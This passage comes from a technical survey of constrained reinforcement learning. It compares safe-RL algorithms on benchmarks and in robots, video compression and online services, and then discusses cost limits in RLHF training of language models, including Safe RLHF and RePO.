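The fairest comparison in the table is between CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, because both build on TRPO. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compares seven constrained methods in the same way, using the same TRPO updates, network size and training procedure for each. Four are CPO, PCPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and a TRPO version of IPO. A fifth learns a separate multiplier for every state, and the other two correct unsafe actions before the robot carries them out. This separates the effect of the constraint from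 that of the underlying learner, which earlier comparisons often mixed up. But GUARD can't be used to rank the first-order methods against each other, because it doesn't include PPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS, CUP or P3O.

### Twelve algorithms on nine tasks

The 2026 CSPO paper has one of the broadest recent comparisons. Belouadah and colleagues ran CSPO and 11 other methods on five running tasks and four navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. They gave each method five runs of 10 million steps, a cost limit of 25 and a network with two layers of 64 units. Results for six of the methods are below, with return before the slash and cost after it. EPO is the penalty method that adapts its penalty during training.

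| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID | C-TRPO | IPO | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 / 24.5 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,190 / 25.3 | 3,043 / 18.0 | 3,124 / 26.6 | 2,755 / 13.9 |
| Humanoid | 6,497 / 18.0 | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,417 / 26.4 | 5,451 / 15.9 | 6,270 / 30.4 | 5,746 / 13.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 / 15.5 | 1,841 / 24.6 | 2,798 / 24.2 | 2,749 / 15.3 | 1,826 / 23.8 | 2,102 / 10.9 |
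| Hopper | 1,692 / 7.1 | 607 / 22.6 | 1,579 / 21.4 | 1,597 / 23.2 | 186 / 27.1 | 1,340 / 12.1 |
| Swimmer | 91 / 4.8 | 64 / 30.5 | 67 / 24.7 | 68 / 16.5 | 45 / 25.6 | 42 / 19.2 |
| CarButton | 0.7 / 23.4 | 0.5 / 25.8 | −1.4 / 32.7 | 0.7 / 34.8 | 1.1 / 34.7 | 0.1 / 24.2 |
| CarGoal | 27.1 / 24.0 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 6.2 / 24.6 | 23.1 / 28.3 | 27.4 / 27.1 | 25.1 / 25.2 |
| PointButton | 10.2 / 24.4 | 9.1 / 24.1 | 1.4 / 24.0 | 6.5 / 28.9 | 7.9 / 28.6 | 6.4 / 24.3 |
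| PointGoal | 23.8 / 23.7 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 6.4 / 25.1 | 19.3 / 24.8 | 23.4 / 27.5 | 20.2 / 24.6 |

CSPO met the cost limit of 25 on all nine tasks, EPO on eight, C-TRPO on six, PPO-Lagrangian and PID on five each, and IPO on one. A strict cut-off at 25 exaggerates some of these differences. For example, PPO-Lagrangian's cost on Humanoid was 25.5 ± 0.7, which exceeds the limit by less than the margin of error. If we count only the tasks where the whole 95 per cent interval lies above 25, PPO-Lagrangian failed on one task, PID on two, C-TRPO on three and IPO on six.

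On the four navigation tasks and on Ant, Humanoid and Hopper, CSPO earned the highest return of any method that met the cost limit. But on all of these except Humanoid, its interval overlaps that of at least one rival within the limit. On CarGoal, PPO-Lagrangian earned slightly more than CSPO at a cost of 26.8, and the interval for that cost included the limit of 25. CSPO's reliable cost control is therefore a stronger argument for it than its returns.

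HalfCheetah is the clear exception. FOCOPS earned 43 per cent more than CSPO, with a return of 2,871 at a cost of 20.3, and PID earned 39 per cent more. CSPO's cost was only 15.5 against a limit of 25, but that doesn't explain the gap, because C-TRPO earned 37 per cent more at almost the same cost. Belouadah and colleagues nevertheless describe CSPO as "consistently achieving the best returns" on the running tasks. Their conference poster lists only six of the nine tasks and omits HalfCheetah. It gives 1,559 as the best baseline return for Hopper, although C-TRPO earned 1,597 within the limit in the paper.

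No method did well on every task. PID was among the best on the running tasks, but its return on CarGoal and PointGoal was about a quarter of CSPO's. CPO's results were better than in 2019. It met the cost limit on Ant and Humanoid, and exceeded it by only about 2 on the two Goal tasks, with returns of 26.7 and 22.6. Its cost on CarButton was 33.3.

Part of the overshoot may come from the mismatch between discounted cost estimates and undiscounted limits. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*, argue that this mismatch can cause large errors in algorithms that predict the next policy's cost, such as CPO and C-TRPO.

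### Why FOCOPS exceeded the limit

FOCOPS did well in its own 2020 experiments, but in the CSPO comparison it exceeded the cost limit on both Goal tasks and had a lower return than most of the other algorithms. Sun and colleagues also ran FOCOPS for their FCPO paper, so we can compare the two sets of results on five tasks.

| Task | FOCOPS in the CSPO paper | FOCOPS in the FCPO paper |
|---|---|---|
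| CarGoal | 20.8 / 31.0 | 19.8 / 30.8 |
| PointGoal | 15.6 / 30.8 | 16.7 / 29.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,871 / 20.3 | 2,875 / 0.5 |
| Humanoid | 5,296 / 26.7 | 5,934 / 20.4 |
| Swimmer | 49 / 30.2 | 45 / 25.2 |

Bad luck with random seeds is an unlikely explanation, because the results on the Goal tasks agree closely. On HalfCheetah the returns match but the costs don't, perhaps because Sun and colleagues switched off the policy's randomness during testing. A robot running just below a speed threshold will cross it less often if its movements are less noisy.

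A more likely cause is the difference in tasks. The 2020 tasks penalised speed or time spent outside a fixed strip, whereas on the Goal tasks the cost jumps from 0 to 1 inside hazards that move between episodes. This makes the cost much harder for the cost network to predict. FOCOPS still did very well on HalfCheetah, where the cost again depends on speed, but it exceeded the limit on Swimmer in both papers, so navigation isn't the only cause.

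Settings probably matter too. Belouadah and colleagues gave FOCOPS a learning rate of 0.01 for its multiplier, λ, compared with 0.035 for PPO-Lagrangian. FOCOPS also normally caps λ. A multiplier that can rise freely should keep rising while the average cost stays at 31, so we would expect the cost to stay above the limit when the multiplier is slow or capped. On CarGoal, FOCOPS took about 40 rounds on average to recover from a violation, while PPO-Lagrangian took 7.

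### Code and tuning

Belouadah and colleagues ran their comparison with *OmniSafe*, a shared code library that Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) created to replace OpenAI's unmaintained code from 2019. Its developers report that they checked their versions of the algorithms against the results in the original papers. A shared library removes many accidental differences between methods, but any mistake or poor default setting in it will affect every paper that uses it.

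Nominally the same algorithm can score very differently in different libraries. Ji and colleagues compared unconstrained PPO in OmniSafe with PPO in two other widely used libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3. On HalfCheetah, PPO scored 3,507 in OmniSafe, 6,299 in Tianshou and 5,075 in Stable-Baselines3. On Ant, it scored highest in OmniSafe, with 4,296, compared with 2,607 in Tianshou and 1,781 in Stable-Baselines3. On Swimmer, it scored seven times as much in Stable-Baselines3 as in Tianshou. These gaps are bigger than most of those between different algorithms in the CSPO table.

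Results can also differ within one library. On Humanoid, unconstrained PPO reached a return of 1,106 in the OmniSafe paper, but PPO-Lagrangian reached 6,415 in the CSPO paper. A cost limit can't raise the best attainable return, so training length or other settings must explain the difference. CPO's results on PointGoal also vary widely. Its return was 22.6 at a cost of 26.9 in the CSPO paper, but only 2.9 at a cost of 19 in Tetteh and Fleming's tests.

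Papers seldom report how much effort went into tuning each method. Belouadah and colleagues gave CSPO a different value of α for running and for navigation, and they compared values of α on PointGoal, one of the nine test tasks. They kept P3O's penalty at 20 and IPO's coefficient at 10 on every task. *SB-TRPO* describes penalty methods as highly sensitive to such choices, so some of CSPO's lead over these methods may reflect better tuning.

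Which algorithm ranks first also depends on which ones are compared. In OmniSafe's published results on CarGoal1, Moghimi and Ávila Pires found that the highest return within the cost limit was 29.1, from RCEPETS, which learns a model of its environment and plans with it. The best method without such a model was a version of TRPO that ends an episode when the budget runs out, with a return of 22.1. The CSPO paper includes neither method among its 12 algorithms, and its best return within the limit on CarGoal was 27.1.

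Researchers who propose a method usually report that it beats the others, as in the CSPO and FCPO papers. Lu and colleagues, however, claim only that their augmented Lagrangian method from May 2026 performs comparably to PPO-Lagrangian and CPO.

### What an average cost leaves out

The costs in the CSPO table are interquartile means, which leave out the lowest and highest quarters of the results before averaging. This makes sense for returns, because one unusual run can distort an average of five. It is more questionable for safety, because the run left out may be the unsafe one. If four runs had a cost of 20 and the fifth had a cost of 100, the ordinary mean would be 36, but the interquartile mean would be 20.

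The figures also cover the last 100 of 500 training rounds, so they describe a mixture of policies rather than the final one. This can hide oscillation between safe and unsafe policies. The figures do not show how often single episodes exceed the limit.

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that most benchmark papers compare only the return and cost of the final policy. Ray and colleagues proposed the cost rate in 2019 to record what happens during training. They count all costs, including those within the limit, because every unsafe contact carries some risk. They acknowledge that the cost rate can't distinguish a run with large swings in cost from a steady run with the same total.

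Belouadah and colleagues report violations during training. On PointGoal, FOCOPS exceeded the cost limit in about 215 of the 350 rounds they counted, compared with 66 for CSPO. The order was different on Humanoid, where CUP exceeded the limit in 36 rounds, FOCOPS in 79 and CSPO in 101. An engineer training a real robot might care more about these counts than about the final returns.

The usual limit of 25 is also lenient for many purposes. In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) report that when the limit is close to zero, Lagrangian methods often either exceed it or meet it without completing the task. The researchers attribute this to errors in the networks that predict future cost. A ranking at 25 may therefore not hold for a designer who can accept almost no collisions.

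Finally, the simulated cost is only a rough stand-in for harm. Safety Gym assigns the same cost to a step inside a hazard, which is a circle marked on the floor, as to a step in contact with a gremlin, which is a moving object, however hard the contact. A robot that crosses one hazard in 25 steps therefore has the same cost as one that hits 25 gremlins for one step each. For a delivery robot among pedestrians, the collisions would be far worse, and an engineer would have to define the cost differently before these rankings could help to choose an algorithm.

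## Cost limits in robots, networks and online services

In a working system, the cost limit usually comes from outside the algorithm, such as from a motor's specification, a customer's request or the number of servers a company owns. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) trains legged robots to cross rough ground under 11 limits. *ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits the energy a small humanoid robot uses to walk. *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) compresses videos to a requested size. *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) chooses which clips to show users of the video platform Kuaishou. *MaRCA* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) divides computing power among advertising requests at the retailer JD.com.

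| Task | Reward | Cost and limit | Who set the limit | Algorithm | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legged robots | following speed commands with smooth, low-torque movement | 11 costs, such as joint angles out of range in at most 2.5% of readings | hardware specification and engineers | IPO with TRPO's steps | two real robots outdoors |
| Small humanoid | steady walking at a set speed | motor energy, at most 60 joules in 24 seconds; lopsided gait | researchers, by trial | PPO-Lagrangian | real robot |
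| Video compression | picture quality | 256 to 768 kilobits per second | the user | MuZero, which plans ahead with a learned model | real encoder, 3,062 clips |
| Video recommendation | watch time | too few shares, downloads and comments; no figure stated | the platform | two-stage policy gradient | live users, one day |
| Advertising | revenue | computing load, within existing capacity | the company | value networks and a price λ | live users, four weeks |

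### Limits instead of weights

Engineers who train walking robots with rewards alone often tune ten or more terms, which can take months according to Kim and colleagues. Kim's team kept only the three rewards in the table and turned everything else into limits. They took the permitted ranges for joint speed and torque from the robot's hardware description file and chose the other limits themselves, such as lifting the feet at least 7 centimetres on average. They trained seven simulated robots weighing from 11 to 135 kilograms, and needed to adjust only one reward weight and a few limits that depend on a robot's size and shape.

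One demonstration compared the effort of tuning limits with that of tuning penalties. A simulated robot that had learned only from rewards for speed and low torque knocked its legs and body against things, slipped, and did not use the gait the engineers wanted. Adding one limit per round fixed these faults in three rounds of training, while adding penalties took nine and ended with weights of 1,000 and 10,000. Along the way, an excessive penalty on slipping cut the speed reward from 0.96 to 0.78. The comparison is a little unfair to penalties, because the same researchers made both attempts and started two of the weights at 1. But the right scale for a weight is hard to guess in advance, whereas a slip limit of 0.1 metres per second is a sensible first guess.

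The limits reduced reward very little compared with well-tuned penalties. On Raibo, the robot for which the researchers had tuned both versions, the error in following commands was 0.367 with limits and 0.359 with penalties when both used the same formula for the tracking reward. When the researchers moved both versions to a robot twice as heavy without retuning them, the version with penalties followed commands much less well.

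Huang and colleagues had no specification for energy use, so they had to tune this limit too, although it has a physical meaning. In simulation, a policy trained with an energy penalty used about 100 joules per episode. They tried limits of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules and chose 60, the lowest of these that did not noticeably slow the robot's learning to stay upright. A finer search found that 50 also worked.

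In runs chosen for their similar speeds, the real robot's motors drew 1.75 watts with the energy limit, 3.91 watts with the tuned penalty and 9.12 watts under a conventional controller that plans with a model of the robot. The researchers had tried nine penalty weights, but the low ones saved little energy and the high ones made the robot fall.

Online services have the same problem with weights. *ACT* (2025), which describes a system used at YouTube, explains that even adding a feature to a model can push a secondary measure below its required level. Engineers would otherwise have to retune the weights for every experiment, so the system automatically holds these measures at their thresholds. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a similar problem with video game characters, where a designer knows which behaviour is unacceptable but not how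 many points to deduct for it.

### Budgets in online services

At JD.com, each advertising request passes through several stages that find and rank candidate adverts, and the system can vary the computing power used at each stage. It picks the allocation with the highest Q − λC, where Q is the expected revenue, C is the computing power used and λ is the weight on C. The computing budget covers all requests together, so a limit on the total is appropriate.

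The right value of λ changes with traffic. A controller that adjusts λ only after the load changes will always lag behind, as λ lags behind cost in PPO-Lagrangian. Jiang and colleagues instead forecast the load ten steps ahead and set λ in advance. In offline tests, this reduced the average overshoot from 2.91 to 0.64 per cent of the budget, while the share of the budget used rose from 92 to 95 per cent.

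In the live test, revenue was 16.67 per cent higher than under fixed rules. With a λ that only reacted to the load, it was 14.93 per cent higher, so most of the gain did not depend on forecasting. The test had no group with unlimited computing power, so it could not measure how much revenue the budget takes away. It also gives no figures for overshoot. Advertisers' sales per unit of spending rose by 1.3 per cent, with an uncertainty of 4 points, so there is no clear evidence that they got better value.

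Video compression needs a different penalty weight for almost every task, because footage of a person talking in front of a still background is easier to compress than a sports clip, and each user can request a different size. Mandhane and colleagues tried a Lagrangian version of MuZero and found that it was hard to tune and performed poorly on both video quality and meeting the target size.

They replaced the multiplier with a reward that compares the agent's results with its own past results. For each video and target, the system keeps running averages of picture quality and overshoot, and a new attempt earns +1 if it does better than these averages and −1 if it does worse. Quality counts only when both the new attempt and the average meet the target. Suppose the target is 500 kilobits per second and the average so far is 520. An attempt at 510 then earns +1 whatever its quality. Once the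 average is below 500, an attempt at 505 earns −1 even if the picture is much better.

At equal quality, the agent's files were 6.28 per cent smaller on average than those from the encoder's standard method, and the agent kept to its targets better. This comparison doesn't measure how much quality is lost to meet a target, which users weigh when they choose one.

At Kuaishou, the researchers first trained a policy to encourage shares, downloads and comments. They then trained a second policy to maximise watch time while staying close to the first. With π_2 as the first policy and A_1 as the advantage in watch time, the target for the second policy is

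π(a | s) ∝ π_2(a | s) · exp( A_1(s, a) / λ ).

This has the same form as FOCOPS's target, but the reference is the policy for shares and comments instead of the agent's previous policy. The live results below are changes relative to the platform's existing system.

| Policy | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted reward | +0.31% | −0.71% | +0.15% | −1.31% |
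| First stage only | +0.12% | +5.01% | +1.95% | −0.10% |
| Both stages | +0.38% | +3.38% | +1.73% | −0.62% |

The two-stage policy did much better on shares than the weighted reward. It also had slightly more watch time, but the difference was below 0.1 per cent, the smallest that Cai and colleagues treat as significant. They call the weighted reward RCPO but describe its weight as chosen in advance, whereas the original RCPO learns its multiplier.

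The two-stage method is also a weak form of constraint. The researchers set λ by hand, and it limits the distance from another policy rather than the number of comments. If comments fell below a required level, training would not raise λ.

### Several limits at once

Cost limits that are each reasonable can be impossible to meet together. Suppose the delivery robot's owner also wants at most 1.5 late parcels a day, and the slow route makes three parcels late while the fast route makes none. To meet this limit, the robot must take the fast route at least half the time, but the limit on near-collisions allows this at most a third of the time. PPO-Lagrangian would give each limit its own multiplier. With equal learning rates, the robot would take the fast route 5/12 of the time on average and exceed each limit by 0.25, while both multipliers kept rising. An engineer who sees the multipliers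 rising like this should check the limits before changing the learning rate.

An algorithm can fail to meet several limits even when they do not conflict. Huang and colleagues added limits on foot clearance, foot speed at contact and self-collision to their original two. With all five, the humanoid fell sooner, and none of the three algorithms they tested met the self-collision limit. They suggest that humanoids have fewer feasible ways to move than four-legged robots, and that the network could not predict self-collisions from the data it received.

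However, they had set the three new limits at values their two-limit policy had already reached, so at least one policy came close to meeting all five. The problem was probably in how the policy was learned. Limits set this way leave almost no slack, which can require very large multipliers. Kim and colleagues met 11 limits with a simulated two-legged robot, Atlas, but their limits were looser. For example, Atlas's feet slipped at 0.35 metres per second on average, against a limit of 0.5.

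Their method also removes IPO's need for a feasible starting policy. They temporarily relax any broken limit to

d_now = max( d, J_C + αd ),

with α = 0.02. For the coin-tossing delivery robot, the temporary limit would be 2.54, just above its cost of 2.5. The barrier then pushes the cost down, and the temporary limit follows it.

This works only if the barrier is strong enough. Let D be the limit on the average cost per step. When a limit is broken, the weight on cost at the start of an update is 1/(tαD), with the reward and cost advantages each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. With t = 100, the weight is 1.4 for the limit of 0.35 on unwanted body motion. Raising either t or α tenfold reduces it to 0.14, and in both tests the robot broke that limit, with costs of 0.45 and 0.44. If the weight is too low, the cost can rise and the temporary limit will rise with it.

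In the same study, the computing time for each CPO update grew in proportion to the number of limits, while the barrier method and P3O barely slowed down. Replacing ten networks with a single network that had a separate output for each cost gave a similar reward with a tenth of the parameters.

### From the simulator to the real world

Legged robots nearly always learn in simulation, where an algorithm controls the simulated cost, not the cost on the real robot. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) counts only two robots that had learned to walk in the real world, and one of them had six legs, which kept it stable.

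Engineers prepare a policy for unknown conditions by varying friction, motor strength and sensor noise between simulated episodes. A limit on expected cost averages over these variations, so a policy can meet it in simulation and break it on the real robot. Suppose the delivery robot trains in a simulator where half the cities are quiet and half are busy. The fast route costs 2 in a quiet city and 6 in a busy one, and the slow route always costs 1. A policy that takes the fast route a third of the time meets a limit of 2 on average, but its expected cost in a busy city is 2.67.

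Raibo's sensors could directly measure only three of its 11 costs, and all three stayed well below their 2.5 per cent limits during about 25 minutes of outdoor walking. Joint angles were out of range in 0.7 per cent of readings, joint speeds in 0.1 per cent and torques in 0.2 per cent. The torque figure was twice as high as in simulation, but the barrier had left a wide margin below the limit. Limits on averages can also permit more than they seem to. For example, a 2.5 per cent limit on body contact allows an average of 1.5 seconds of contact per minute.

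The humanoid's energy use depended on the simulator. Huang and colleagues trained the policies in Isaac Gym and then tested them in two other simulators. All figures are in watts.

| Target speed | Limit | Isaac Gym | MuJoCo | Gazebo | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m/s | 2.5 | 2.20 | 2.00 | 2.37 | 1.75 |
| 0.15 m/s | 2.9 | 2.24 | 2.71 | 2.97 | not reported |
| 0.20 m/s | 3.3 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 3.51 | not reported |

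At the two higher speeds, the policies stayed within the limit in their training simulator but slightly exceeded it in Gazebo, another simulator. On the real robot, the energy-limited policy used less power than in any simulator, while the policy with a tuned penalty used about a quarter more than in training. An engineer could not have predicted both changes from the simulations. Even the measurement on the real robot covers only the motors' mechanical power, not the energy they lose as heat.

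The researchers traced failures on the real robot to mismatched motor-control settings, stiff ankles that reacted to sensor noise, and sensor drift. They also note that a limit suited to flat ground may be wrong on stairs, where the robot has to lift its feet higher.

Video compression avoids most of this gap because the agent trains on the real encoder and learns from actual file sizes.

### Penalties, early termination and action filters

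Engineers often choose something simpler than a cumulative limit, such as a tuned penalty. A penalty is the better choice when less of a quantity is always better and no particular threshold matters. Kim and colleagues kept torque and smoothness as rewards for this reason. Huang and colleagues still used 12 reward terms, including a penalty for self-collisions, which they had failed to control with a limit. Penalties also make sense if the engineer needs to train only one robot and can make many attempts.

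Ending the episode at a violation suits limits that apply at every step, if training takes place in a simulator where episodes can be restarted freely. *CaT* (2024) uses a random version of this rule, in which a violation ends the agent's future rewards with some probability. If the agent expects a further return of 50, a 10 per cent chance of termination lowers that expected return by 5. The method needs no multiplier and very little extra code. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) uses it to avoid penalties that are hard to tune.

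The rule works only if future rewards are positive on balance. The three rewards that Kim and colleagues use are never positive, so an agent trained on them could gain by breaking a limit and ending the episode. Termination, like any per-step limit, also does not cap the total cost.

In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) tested random termination on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The reward was mainly for following speed commands, and the costs were joint torque, joint speed, joint acceleration and how fast the joint commands changed. They based the limits on measurements of an ordinary walking policy and made them much tighter for the arms than for the legs. Termination became possible at 70 per cent of a limit and more likely as the policy approached and passed it.

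On the real robot, average upper-body acceleration was 1.75 radians per second squared with the new method, compared with 3.82 for a policy with tuned smoothness penalties. The legs improved by only 6 per cent. In simulation, the new method's return for following commands was 35.0, compared with 36.0 for the tuned penalties. A policy with a weaker penalty reached 39.0 but often moved too abruptly. The smoother arms therefore reduced the return by about 3 per cent relative to the tuned penalties.

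Most of the improvement came from the tighter arm limits. In simulation, upper-body acceleration under CaT was 7.19 when the loose leg limits applied to the whole body. Separate arm limits reduced this to 4.00, and the early warning at 70 per cent further reduced it only to 3.80. Starting the warning at 50 per cent made training collapse, with a return of 27.5 and more violations. Even with the best settings, the robot still exceeded some limits on about one step in a thousand.

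If even one violation is unacceptable, an engineer needs a filter that checks each action before the machine carries it out. A typical filter replaces the policy's action with the nearest one a model predicts to be safe. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) applies such a filter to trained policies on real robots. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) puts an optimiser between the policy and the joints of a six-legged robot, so engineers can change the limits after training.

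Cooling systems use similar safeguards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments from 2022 in two commercial buildings, where an agent recommended settings for the cooling equipment. Separate network outputs predicted energy use and each quantity that had to stay within bounds, and the agent searched for the best safe action. If it found none, it handed control back to the building's existing controller. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that a method that corrected actions and learned from an existing controller caused far fewer temperature violations than reward shaping. It also warns that evidence from working data centres has not kept up with the development of algorithms.

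A filter needs a model that predicts the effect of an action, and a safe action to fall back on. It is much less useful when harm builds up slowly. A filter could make the delivery robot brake for a pedestrian, but it couldn't easily control how often the robot takes the fast route, because no single trip breaks a limit on average cost. A cumulative limit can control this, so a careful engineer would use both a filter and a cumulative limit.

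## Cost limits in training language models

A language model's choice of reply resembles the delivery robot's choice of route. The prompt x is the state, the reply y is the action, and the episode ends after one reply. (In the software, each token, a word or part of a word, is a separate action, but the scores arrive only after the last one.) Engineers usually fine-tune such a model by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its score becomes the reward. A cost limit adds another model that scores harm:

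maximise E[ R(x, y) ] − β·KL(π, π_ref), subject to E[ C(x, y) ] ≤ d.

The reward R is the helpfulness score, the cost C is the harm score, and π_ref is the model before this stage of training. The KL term keeps the new model close to π_ref, where the scores are more reliable. Refusing to answer has a low cost and usually a low reward.

### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) present *Safe RLHF* as the first method to combine RLHF with constrained reinforcement learning. Their labellers checked each reply against 14 categories of harm, such as violence and privacy violations, then ranked replies to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness than a refusal. Labellers agreed with each other 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety,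 but only 62 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

The reward model learns from rankings alone. If people prefer y₁ to y₂, training raises σ(R(y₁) − R(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Only differences between scores matter, so a score of zero has no meaning. A cost limit needs a meaningful zero, so the cost model learns from harm labels as well as rankings. The harm labels push C above 0 for harmful replies and below 0 for harmless ones. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a dataset with both rankings and harm labels, reports no significant correlation between the helpfulness score and the safety label.

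Dai and colleagues first state the limit as C ≤ 0 for every reply. They then relax it to a limit on the average, because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the safety of every possible reply. The rest is PPO-Lagrangian with a different multiplier update:

log λ ← log λ + αλ(J_C − d).

This keeps λ positive but makes it slow to grow when it is small. With α = 0.04 and a violation of 2, one update raises λ by 8 per cent if λ is 1, but by less than 1 per cent if λ is 0.1.

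Researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, in three rounds. The cost limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. From the second round on, they also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. Labellers judged 53.08 per cent of the original model's replies harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent for the final model. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it would beat the original in about 89 per cent of comparisons for helpfulness and 80 per cent for harmlessness. However, the original model was weak and each round added new prompts and labels, so these improvements can't all be attributed to the cost limit.

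A comparison with seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100, better isolates the effect of the learned multiplier. With GPT-4 as the judge, weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more favoured one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 improved results on both goals, but by less than the learned multiplier did.

### Computing the multiplier before training

No fixed λ singles out the delivery robot's best policy, but adding a KL term changes that. For a given λ, the best policy is now

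π_λ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( (R(x, y) − λC(x, y)) / β ),

which is FOCOPS's target with the starting model in place of the previous policy. Suppose the robot starts from a coin toss and β is 1. At λ = 1.56, the only optimal policy is p = 1/3, so a designer who knew this λ could train the robot once on a fixed reward.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, calculate λ before training. Substituting π_λ into the Lagrangian gives the dual function

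g(λ) = λd + β·E_x[ log E_y exp( (R(x, y) − λC(x, y)) / β ) ],

where the replies y come from π_ref. An engineer can therefore estimate g without training anything. The researchers sampled 128 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, scored them and found the λ that minimises g. They then fine-tuned the model once, on pairs of replies that they ranked using R − λC.

The estimate of g could be unreliable because a few of the 128 replies may dominate the inner average. With β = 0.1, a reply whose combined score is 1 point higher counts about 22,000 times as much. In tests with eight limits, though, the calculation predicted the fine-tuned models' safety scores well, and the models came close to meeting their limits. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Huang and colleagues report a better trade-off between helpfulness and safety than Safe RLHF's. A fixed weight can therefore compete with a learned multiplier,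 and the seven weights in the Safe RLHF comparison may have missed the best value.

Other papers change different parts of the procedure. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the multipliers and proves that the final policy converges. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates its reply.

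### Limits on the reward score

A constraint can also stop training from pushing a reward score too high. Reward models only approximate human judgement, and beyond some point replies get worse as the score rises. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) call that point the proxy point in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*.

Researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely the model's wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether its reply had the same purpose, such as asking a question. An average of other automatic measures stood in for human ratings. When training maximised either score alone, this average rose and then fell. The score at which the average peaked is called the proxy point. Because the two scores are correlated, the best combination of the two differed from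 their separate proxy points.

The paper's most successful method keeps the model as close as possible to the starting model while holding each score at its proxy point. Its multipliers can be negative, so they can also push a score down. The method did better than PPO with tuned fixed weights and held up better when training ran three times as long. Setting the targets 10 per cent higher or lower gave worse results, which supports the idea that the proxy points matter.

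The method needs some access to the true measure of quality. Finding the proxy points took about ten training runs, although a variant searches for them during a single run. The test is small, with one task and no human raters. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) has since applied the method to a reward model that is a language model.

### How safe replies can pay for a harmful one

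In Safe RLHF, a harmless reply has a negative cost, whereas the delivery robot's count of near-collisions can't go below zero. Suppose the limit is 0 and a model answers ten prompts. Nine replies have a cost of −3 each, and one, which gives instructions for a serious crime, has a cost of 20. The average is −0.7, so the model meets its limit. If the nine harmless replies were more cautious, at −5 each, the tenth could have a cost as high as 45 and the model would still meet the limit, even though the extra caution would not make the tenth reply any less harmful.

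The multiplier doesn't prevent this, because λ is the same for every prompt. At λ = 0.5, replacing a refusal with a cost of −3 with a harmful reply with a cost of 20 adds a penalty of 11.5. If we ignore the KL term, the model gives the harmful reply whenever its helpfulness score exceeds the refusal's by more than 11.5 points. Harmful replies therefore concentrate on the prompts where the reward model scores them highest relative to refusals.

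Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In one test, they started with a model whose average cost already met the limit although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer. Their own method, RePO, aims for C ≤ 0 on every reply and maximises

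E[ R − λ·max(0, C) ] − β·KL(π, π_ref).

For the ten replies above, the average of max(0, C) is 2, and making the harmless replies more cautious can't reduce it. RePO adds a multiple of this average to λ after each update, so λ never falls, though it has a cap. In practice, RePO trains the model on helpfulness alone when a reply is harmless, and on both helpfulness and cost when it is harmful.

The table compares the two methods on two models. The helpfulness column shows the change in the average reward score from the starting model.

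| Model and training | Helpfulness | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, start | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| with Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| with RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, start | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| with Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| with RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

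With Safe RLHF, Alpaca's average cost was far below zero, but the cost model classified more than 9 per cent of its replies as unsafe. RePO lowered this share without reducing helpfulness. The Llama results are the fairer comparison, because Peng and colleagues used the Safe RLHF model released by its developers for Alpaca. RePO doesn't guarantee its per-reply limit either, since 4 to 9 per cent of its replies still had a positive cost.

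### Limits on the worst replies

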